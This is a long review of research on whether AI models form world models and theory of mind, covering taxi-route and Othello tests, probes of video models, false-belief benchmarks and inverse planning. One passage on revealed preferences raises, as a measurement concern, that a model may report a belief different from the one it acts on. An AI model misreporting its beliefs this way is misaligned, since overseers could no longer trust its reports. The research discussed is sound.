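Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a case where the usual tests were far too lenient. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their data. The networks chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location.

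A valid next step can be very weak evidence that a system is keeping track of its environment, as the researchers show with a variant of Connect-4. The board has seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and play continues until all of them are full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is off limits only once it is full.

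The researchers therefore looked at longer sequences. Their *compression* test takes two routes that end in the same state. A taxi that reaches a corner by going north and then east can take the same streets from there as one that went east and then north, so the network should accept the same continuations after both routes. Their *distinction* test takes two routes that end in different states. It finds the shortest continuations that are possible after the first route but not the second, and checks whether the network accepts them after the first and rejects them after the second. If there are ten of these continuations and the network gets six right, its recall is 60%. Both tests use only the network's outputs, so they can check a conclusion drawn from probes.

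The taxi networks' maps were far from coherent. When the researchers reconstructed the street plan implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Such a reconstruction can exaggerate the problem, because a network gives every turn some probability and the researchers have to decide how probable a turn must be to count as allowed. But the networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers added detours, which a driver with a good map could handle.

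The same tests also gave different results for two Othello networks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both led to the same board. When a small fraction of its moves were swapped for other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem, possibly because random games include many positions that good players avoid.

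### What carries over to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network draws on a world model when it learns something new. Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to generalize from a few examples in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned the state of an Othello board, it should generalize from new examples based on that state.

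To test this, a researcher gives every possible board a random label, 0 or 1. She trains the network a little further on a small set of games with their labels, then has it label games it has not seen. There is no right answer for a new board, but two games that lead to the same board should get the same label. She repeats this with many random labellings and calculates two scores:

- Respecting state = P(same label | same board)
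- Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

A network that labelled everything 1 would get a perfect 1 for respecting state, but 0 for distinguishing it.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares the study's simplest environment to a frog hopping along a row of lily pads. Networks did well with two or three pads but worse as the number grew. In Othello, they tended to group together boards that had the same legal next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently.

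That seems to conflict with the edits, which showed that an Othello network uses its internal representation of the board. Both results could be right. If a network uses the board to find legal moves, its final layers may contain mostly information about the moves, and a little extra training will build on whatever information is easiest to access.

In the study's main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, including those in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit its predictions, they got a different nonsensical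 law for each sample of the data.

But predicting an orbit doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler did it with ellipses decades before Newton. The result shows that the network hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could apply after a little more training, but it may still have had a decent model of the shapes of orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the original study left the reason unclear. The test still seems to measure something useful, because models that scored better on it also did better on new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

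### Representing what someone else believes

To predict where its owner will look, the robot needs separate representations of where the knives are and where she thinks they are. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in two models that take in video and text. In their stories, two characters move between three rooms on a grid and can't see through closed doors.

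The researchers paired the stories with statements about beliefs and labelled whether each statement was correct from a character's point of view and from that of someone who saw everything. They trained a linear probe on each *attention head*, a part of the network that gathers information from elsewhere in the input. From the middle layers onwards, probes on many heads could distinguish correct statements about the character's belief from incorrect ones. In one head, the activations for the four combinations of labels formed separate clusters. Shifting the activations of the most informative heads along the directions found by the probes also improved the models' answers.

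This evidence is promising but ambiguous. The accompanying text described what each character could perceive, so a probe might be picking up that description. A baseline computed from the text alone would show how much the description explains. The probes also learned to separate correct statements from incorrect ones, so pushing in their direction may have improved the results by making the model favour correct answers, without changing what it represents about anyone's belief.

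An edit like the ones in Othello would be more convincing. In the kitchen example, a researcher could change only the robot's representation of the owner's belief, from "drawer" to "shelf". The robot should then predict that she will look on the shelf, but still take the same route to the knives itself.

### Physics that a video model doesn't show

Video generators often produce physically wrong scenes, but their activations may still distinguish possible events from impossible ones. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested this in three *video diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a video. To get activations for an existing video, they ran the process backwards, from the video to noise, in 100 steps. They then tested whether linear probes on these activations could identify the impossible clips, such as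 those where an object vanished behind a screen or hung in the air without support.

Averaged over two benchmarks, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for the diffusion model WAN-1.3B and 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2, compared with 50% for guessing. This was surprising because V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting missing parts of videos in an abstract form, which seems a more natural way to learn physics than removing noise, as diffusion models do. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input did no better than chance, so the networks' own processing had made the difference detectable.

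The 10-point lead is less general than it looks. Each figure averages over all of a model's layers, so a model that concentrates the information in a few layers would score lower. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras, every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the diffusion models were about level with the others.

The type of probe matters too. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tested probes on pairs of similar clips, one possible and one impossible. They counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both clips right, so guessing would score 25%. More than half of the pairs came from one of the benchmarks that Esmati and colleagues had used.

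| Model | Linear probe | Probe that can compare moments in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 94.4% |

The diffusion model scored slightly higher than V-JEPA with linear probes but much lower with the stronger probe, so the two studies are compatible. Diffusion models may represent some physical information in a simpler form, while V-JEPA's activations contain more information that a capable probe can recover.

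Neither study establishes that the models use this information. Esmati and colleagues added noise to each layer of WAN in turn. Noise in the early layers made its videos least plausible, although the information was easiest to read around layer 22 of 30. But noise disrupts everything a layer does, and the researchers judged plausibility with their own probes. In Othello, by contrast, changing one disc in the model's internal representation of the board led it to produce the moves that the change made legal.

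### From concepts to principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort such findings into three tiers of understanding. *Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different appearances of one thing, as a robot would if it represented the words "the big knife" and a photograph of that knife in the same way. *State-of-the-world understanding* means representing particular facts and tracking changes to them, such as the knives' move to the shelf. *Principled understanding* means having a compact rule that covers many facts, such as that objects stay where they are until something moves them.

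Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the lowest tier is a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in descriptions in several languages. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider this sort of influence important because, on the accounts of representation they draw on, a pattern represents the bridge only if it both correlates with the bridge and helps explain how the model succeeds at tasks involving it.

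In this scheme, the Othello board belongs to the middle tier, and the rotations in Freeborn's addition task belong to the top one. The orbit network did not reach the top tier for gravity, even though it predicted positions well. Beckmann and Queloz also expect a network to contain compact rules alongside memorized facts and shortcuts, so finding a good mechanism doesn't show that the network will use it on the next problem.

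For this reason, internal evidence is better for explaining why a network succeeds than for showing how far that success extends. The Othello network could have reached its 0.01% error rate without representing the board, but the edits ruled that out. In the taxi study, the favourable internal evidence gave little indication of how the networks would handle a detour, and only a behavioural test revealed the problem.

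Activations may also help catch mistakes. Cao and colleagues measured how far the Othello network's activations moved between turns and used this to detect illegal moves without any labelled examples. Their best version ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. It also uses activations from the next few turns, so it can't yet serve as an early warning.

All of these methods need access to the activations. Li, Liu and colleagues could ask GPT-4o their questions about beliefs, but they ran their probes on LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, whose weights are public. Outside researchers can study most leading commercial models only through their answers and actions.

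## Can AI systems tell what another agent believes?

A false-belief test needs only a written story and an answer, so researchers can give one to any chatbot, including those whose activations they can't see. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such tests to GPT-3.5 in early 2023. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), it got 93% of his questions right, about the level of a nine-year-old.

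Kosinski argued from this that either language models had acquired theory of mind, or the tests psychologists had long used on children didn't measure it. He favoured the first explanation. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but the dispute over its answers shaped later tests.

### The transparent bag

In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". When the story continued and Sam opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" a 100% probability. It seemed to distinguish the contents of the bag from Sam's belief about them.

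*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story so that Sam had no reason to expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing it contained chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

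In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself. A model could make this mistake if it had learned from similar stories that the answer is always the place the object was moved from.

Not all the results were this clear. When the story of the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite because the researcher had typed an extra space before one sentence. Since a stray space can change an answer, the answer to any single question is weak evidence.

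Ullman still thinks that failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that correctly answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 and fails on 213 × 261 would score 99%, but the failure suggests that it has memorized small products instead of learning to multiply. Ullman also rejects Kosinski's claim that there are only two options, because a test that works for people, such as the bar exam or a test for children, may not work for machines.

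The 2024 version of Kosinski's study used 40 newly written tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 had, probably because the test was stricter, since GPT-4 was the stronger model.

### From seeing to knowing

A model might fail on the transparent bag because it lacks knowledge about bags rather than the ability to reason about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. In their stories, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of, for example, ice cream labelled "jam". The model had to choose which of the two foods she loves eating, so guessing would get 50%.

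| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann take these results to show that many of the errors came from a poor model of the world. A system that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may not infer that people can see what is inside.

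The table supports this only in part. Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference. The large gain came from stating that the woman recognized the contents, which nearly gives away what she believes. Given that information, GPT-4 could usually work out what she wanted. It failed to infer what she knew from what she saw, and that inference depends on knowledge about minds as much as about containers.

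Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which people also did worse when the story was altered to make the container transparent, although models did much worse than people. In the same study, GPT-4 matched or beat people on standard tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. But Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4 had probably seen many of those tests in training. On ToMBench, which other researchers wrote from scratch in 2024 to avoid this problem, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

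### A conversation with someone missing

Test stories often state who knows what, for example that Carlos didn't see somebody move the apple. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) instead uses conversations that people leave and rejoin, and the AI system has to work out what they missed. The benchmark has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions.

The following case is adapted from the paper's main example. Linda, David, Sally and Kailey are talking about Linda's new dog.

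| What happens | Who knows the breed | Who knows the dog's trick |
|---|---|---|
| Linda mentions her new dog | Linda | Linda |
| Kailey leaves to get coffee | Linda | Linda |
| Linda says the dog is a golden retriever | Linda, David, Sally | Linda |
| Kailey comes back | Linda, David, Sally | Linda |
| Linda says the dog can shake hands | Linda, David, Sally | Everyone |

The model reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed. It then gets six types of question about the breed:

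1. What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?
2. The same question, with a choice between "a golden retriever" and "she doesn't know".
3. Which people know the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?"
4. Does David know the answer? Does Kailey? (And so on for each person.)
5. Which people know that Linda's dog is a golden retriever?
6. Does Sally know this? Does Kailey? (And so on.)

Every answer depends on Kailey having been away when Linda named the breed, but a model can get some of them right without recognizing this. Guessing gets the second question right half the time. Always answering "yes" to the fourth question is right for three of the four people. A model that names only Linda, because the dog is hers, correctly leaves Kailey off the lists but wrongly leaves off David and Sally.

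Kim and colleagues therefore give credit for a set of questions only if all the answers are right. The score they use to compare models with people leaves out the first question, which is harder to mark. In 2023, people got 87.5% of sets entirely right, and GPT-4 got 26.6% even when told to think step by step. A smaller model trained on FANTOM did about as well as people on individual types of question, but got 53.7% of sets entirely right.

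Newer models do much better. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets, GPT-5.5 got 67.4% of the sets entirely right, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%. A language model marked the answers this time, so the exact size of the improvement since 2023 is uncertain.

The remaining gap may also look larger than it is. If a model got each of the five types of question right 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get only 66% of sets entirely right. People had fewer chances to make a mistake, because Kim and colleagues asked them only three types of question, leaving out the yes-or-no questions they thought would be redundant for people. The human score also comes from only 32 sets. The student volunteers got 28 of them right, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%.

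Some of the newer models' errors were mistakes about who was present. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as having heard it. Models also made the opposite mistake, leaving people off lists of who knew something unless the conversation explicitly showed them learning it.

### Searching for stories that a model fails

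A fixed set of conversations gets easier as models improve, and it may end up in their training data. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead presents ExploreToM, a program that builds new stories tailored to the model being tested.

The program has a list of possible actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody a secret. Each action has rules for updating what every character knows. Suppose Beth salts an apple while Diane secretly watches. The program records that Diane knows the apple is salted, but that Beth doesn't know that Diane knows. It can then generate questions with correct answers from its records, without relying on a language model to get the answers right.

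To find hard stories, the program starts with short ones and asks the model questions about each. It then extends the story with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the share of questions the model gets right, and h is a penalty for stories that seem unlikely to meet the tester's requirements, such as having four characters. Suppose the model gets 40% of the questions about one story right, and the penalty is 0.1. Its f is 0.5. Another story has no penalty, but the model gets 70% right, so its f is 0.7. The program adds more actions to the first story and tests the model again.

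In December 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy on the resulting stories ranged from 9% to 77%, depending on which actions the program could use. Llama-3.1-70B's ranged from 0% to 75%. These scores don't measure accuracy on ordinary stories, since a model that failed only 10 stories in 1,000 would score 0% on a test made up of those 10. They also can't show which model is better, because each model got stories chosen to defeat it in particular.

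The failures still help show what goes wrong. Sclar and colleagues found that models often lost track of where things were, even when the question wasn't about anyone's beliefs. This makes it hard for them to identify who is mistaken about an object's location.

### More kinds of question

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted or invented 46 kinds of task, covering emotions, desires, intentions and perception as well as beliefs, and wrote more than 8,500 multiple-choice questions. The best of the 22 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%, while Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%.

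Despite their higher average scores, the models did poorly on questions about what another person can perceive. Their median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Human experts agreed on the answers to all of these questions. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on a task that children master earlier, judging whether people know something from what they have seen. GPT-4 failed to make the same inference in the transparent container example.

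However, the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so they might do better if they could work through the scene first. The questions are also less varied than their number suggests. The researchers made one task, about imagining a scene from somebody else's position, by swapping new objects into five examples, so a model that misunderstands one of the five will probably repeat the mistake many times.

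A correct answer doesn't show most of what a model has inferred. For example, suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also answer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to think that, because he didn't see the move.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list all the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 short stories. It scored the lists with F1, which falls if a model invents beliefs or leaves them out. In May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 61.6 out of 100, and answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs, with 58.0, but last of nine models on the ordinary questions, with 54.0%. In some stories, a model answered every question correctly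 but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was away.

Scores depend on the reference lists and on the model that judges the matches, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.6 doesn't mean that it missed 38% of the beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and lists it wrote for 21 other stories scored only 72.9 against lists by human experts. Two careful readers can differ over which beliefs are worth listing. The choice of judge matters even more, since scores rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama 3.3 replaced GPT-5 as the model that decided which beliefs matched. The order of the models changed little, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for measuring how much any of them understands.

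### Beliefs about beliefs

Bob's belief about Alice's belief is a *second-order* belief. Adding more people or steps makes the chain longer, as in "Anne thinks that Bob believes that Carol knows". Street and colleagues wrote new questions about such chains and used them to compare five models with adults. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on sixth-order questions.

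This result is impressive for a model from 2023, but it may reflect memory more than an understanding of people. Adults rarely need to follow a chain of six people's beliefs about each other's beliefs. Any chain that long is also hard to keep in mind, whereas a language model can refer back to every word of the sentence.

Second-order questions, about what one person thinks another believes, aren't always harder for models than first-order questions, about what one person believes. In CogToM, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. But in FANTOM's 2023 results, most models did slightly better on second-order questions. If Kailey doesn't know a dog's breed, "Kailey doesn't know" may also be the right answer to a question about what David thinks she believes, so the second-order question may require no extra reasoning. A fair test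 needs stories in which the two questions have different answers, such as one in which David wrongly assumes that Kailey heard the dog is a golden retriever.

### How far can language statistics go?

A model may also get the right answer because that answer matches what usually appears in text. Hu and colleagues imagine that Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because that is where people keep forks.

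Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, wrote each story in matched versions. In one, the character is away when somebody moves the object, so the right answer is the old location. In the other, the character is present, so the right answer is the new location. Because of this control, a model that always chose one place, such as the kitchen, or always chose the old location, would get only half of them right.

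They gave 192 such passages to 41 models whose weights are public, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average was 56.4%. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size.

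These results suggest that someone could learn a good deal about beliefs from patterns in language, but perhaps not everything people know. They don't show how the best systems perform, because the study left out leading commercial models and measured the first word a model would produce, before it could reason. Most of the other scores here also come from models older than those that nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 in autumn 2026.

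A model that passes well-controlled tests may still lack a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B and found a group of attention heads in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Such a representation could be an outdated belief or a photograph of a kitchen drawer taken before the knives were moved. The researchers conclude that the model relies partly on a general mechanism for detecting such differences, although it may also have something specific to beliefs.

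A general method that works reliably is enough for someone who only wants to know where the owner will look for her knives. Correct answers across matched versions, new stories and linked questions are good evidence of *literal theory of mind*, the ability to state correctly what another agent thinks or will do. Separate tests are needed to show whether a system uses those answers when it acts. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games as such a test and found that GPT-5 adapted to more sophisticated opponents.

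### Unclear questions

In one FANTOM conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin doesn't believe that Nina knows about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. In the 2026 rerun, a model answered that he does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

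The model's answer accounts for Collin's own false belief and the answer key does not, yet the model lost credit for the whole question set. Human checkers had already removed about 8.6% of FANTOM's question sets as faulty, but not this one.

Some of Ullman's stories have a similar problem. In one, Mark and John come back just after Mark moves the cat, and the story states that "they" don't know what happened while they were away. A reader could conclude that Mark has forgotten moving the cat. Hu and colleagues discuss a version of the transparent bag story which adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents. Nobody would normally mention this, so a reader may assume it matters and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

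The wording of a test can also help a model answer correctly. Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because people often write "thinks" when somebody is wrong. This association leads to the correct answer in a false-belief story, even if the reader has lost track of who saw what, but to the wrong answer in the matched story where John saw the book being moved.

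A tester can remove many unclear questions by first giving them to people and dropping any that people answer differently. CogToM's questions about perception pass this check, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the models' low scores on them. It also doesn't explain Opus 4.8's mistake about Nathaniel, because he hadn't yet arrived when Josue talked about Ecuador.

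## Can AI systems infer an agent's goals from its behaviour?

A false-belief story usually tells the reader what the character wants, but a household robot has to work out what its owner wants. If she walks past the fruit bowl and starts searching a cupboard at the far end of the kitchen, the robot must infer from her movements alone both what she is looking for and what she thinks the cupboard contains.

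### Planning in reverse

A planner starts with a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do. *Inverse planning* starts with what somebody did and works out which goals and beliefs would have led to it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another this way. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs),

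where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that somebody with that goal and those beliefs would act this way. The second is the *prior*, the probability of that goal and those beliefs before anyone saw the action.

Suppose a man is standing near a box he believes holds apples. He passes it and walks 50 steps to a basket he believes holds oranges. Before he walks, it is equally likely that he likes both fruits, dislikes apples or dislikes oranges.

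| His taste | Prior | Chance that he would walk to the basket | Prior × chance | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| Dislikes apples | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Dislikes oranges | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

The probability that he dislikes apples rises from one third to 0.9. The walk is informative because it takes effort. If the box and the basket were equally close, a man who likes both fruits might choose the basket half the time, and the probability would rise to only 0.62.

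The chances in the table also allow for the fact that people don't always choose the best action. Baker and colleagues' model includes a number that sets how reliably a person does so. If people chose almost at random, with chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the walk would raise the probability only to 0.4.

In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Their ratings closely followed the predictions of inverse planning. For example, when the dot went around a wall that had a gap offering a shorter route to goal B, people rated B as less likely than when the wall was solid.

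### Separating goals from beliefs

The calculation about the fruit assumed that the observer knew what the man believed. Suppose he is equally likely to believe the opposite, that the oranges are in the box and the apples are in the basket. Two explanations then fit his walk equally well. He may dislike apples and think they are in the box, or dislike oranges and think they are in the box. Each dislike has a probability of 47.5%. The observer learns that the man probably dislikes whatever he thinks is in the box, but not which fruit that is. Watching him repeat the walk wouldn't help identify the fruit, but seeing him look into the box first would.

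The same ambiguity arises when judging whether somebody is being helpful. In an example from *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she thought the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she thought it was on the table.

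*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that it is hard to infer what an AI system values from its choices, because different preferences can explain the same choice if the system's beliefs differ. Suppose a medical AI decides to treat a patient. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that she is ill, it must consider a missed illness more than 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If it thinks the chance is 60%, it could consider a missed illness the lesser mistake. The researchers therefore also ask the model for its probability of illness, although the model may report a different probability from the one it acts on.

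*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows more generally that for any behaviour without randomness, some combination of goals and beliefs would make that behaviour the only optimal one. For example, repeatedly walking into a wall is optimal for someone who wants to do that. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out every strange explanation, so an observer needs a prior that makes some goals more plausible than others.

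With a reasonable prior, a longer stretch of behaviour can reveal both goals and beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but he walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of the scene judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appeared. His walk to the second spot fits a desire for either Lebanese or Mexican food, and his return counts against Lebanese.

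A program that inferred beliefs and desires together predicted people's average ratings well across 73 such scenarios, with correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew which trucks were there had correlations of 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs.

### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues argue that a system has a theory of mind only if it has a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model can differ from the one people use, but it must be coherent, abstract and consistent. They tested GPT-4o for each property.

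A *coherent* model combines costs, desires and beliefs systematically to predict actions. The researchers tested this with a box and a basket like those in the example above, except that each could hold apples, oranges or both. They asked GPT-4o which container the man would open in all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his tastes and the actual contents, which he could not see. Its predictions matched rules that used beliefs, desires and distance better than rules that left out any of these. But the task was easy, because the man should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes. Always answering "the box" would therefore be right about 85% of the time.

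An *abstract* model applies the same principles to situations that look different. In the second study, the man was at a foreign film festival and didn't speak the language. One film started in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each could be an action film, a romance or both. The drawback of an option was now the wait rather than the walk. Every question about fruit had a counterpart about films, so a model with one set of principles should have given matching answers.

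| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between its answers about fruit and films |
|---|---|
| The man's action, from his beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| His beliefs, from his action and desires | 0.78 |
| His desires, from his action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together, from his action | 0.39 |

The 0.48 for actions is a correlation, not the share of answers that matched. Since most of the right answers are "the box" or "the first film", the correlation depends heavily on the exceptions. For example, if a model answered every question about fruit correctly but recognized only 9 of the 36 cases in which the man should wait for the later film, its answers would match in 89% of cases, but its correlation would be 0.47.

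The higher figure for beliefs may not reflect much skill at inferring them from behaviour. The prompts also stated what the containers held or what the films were, so a model that assumed the man was right would give matching answers.

The two worlds also differ in a way that could lower the correlations. A man who dislikes apples can take an orange from a box that holds both, but a man who dislikes action films can't watch only the romance in an action romance, so he might reasonably wait for a pure romance. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people's answers, so we don't know how closely a person's answers about fruit and films would match.

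A model is *consistent* if its conclusions from an agent's actions agree with its own predictions of how agents act. For instance, if a model gives a man who likes both fruits a 5% chance of walking to the basket, it should not explain the walk by saying that he likes both. The third study applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions to calculate what it should infer about beliefs and desires, then compared this with what it did infer. The study also used a more lenient check, feeding the inferred beliefs and desires back to GPT-4o to see whether it would predict the original action.

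GPT-4o fell short of a near-perfect score on both checks, for fruit and for films. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. The shortfall alone does not establish that, because the two could be partly consistent, but it does count against GPT-4o using a single causal model for both.

All three studies tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, though the researchers expected other models to do similarly. A false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In every condition, GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the container where a character believed an object was. GPT-4o gave that container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's erratic answers are a poor guide to later models, but not whether GPT-5 would be more consistent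 about desires.

### Watching people search

Benchmarks of goal inference often use more realistic scenes. In MMToM-QA, the AI system has to say what a person searching an apartment is probably looking for. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes how some systems use a language model for only one part of inverse planning. A program tracks what the person could believe as they open each container, and the language model estimates how likely each action would be for each goal and belief. The program then combines these estimates over the whole search.

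For example, suppose someone opens the fridge and then a cupboard. The language model might estimate that a person looking for wine would open the fridge with a probability of 0.4 and, finding none, open a cupboard with a probability of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.2. If the estimates for a person looking for a plate were 0.05 and 0.6, the product would be 0.03. If these were the only two possible goals and were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person is looking for wine would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03), or about 87%. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports that combining a language model with inverse planning in this way inferred goals on MMToM-QA more accurately than GPT-4 alone.

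Liao and colleagues' system also keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. With GPT-4o as its language model, it scored 95% on MMToM-QA and 92.6% on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark of social interactions. When an object moved without a character's knowledge, the separate records raised accuracy about that character's beliefs from 22% to 99%. The system identified the object's actual location 100% of the time with or without them. Removing the part that matches evidence to the kind of mental state in question lowered accuracy on MuMA-ToM's questions about social goals from 84% to 68%. For example, Kevin hearing Jessica's advice is evidence about what he believes, but what the advice reveals about her goal depends on what she believed.

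Multiple-choice questions list the possible goals, so they don't test whether a model can suggest goals itself. Fung and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which models inferred the goal of someone wearing a recording device from video, sound and digital records. The best model chose the right goal 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to suggest goals themselves, their suggestions were relevant only 55% of the time.

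To infer a person's goal, an observer also has to consider what the person could have done instead. If a man passes a box without opening it, an observer learns something about his goal only by realizing that he could have opened it. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests usually skip this step, and uses a language model to generate the alternatives.

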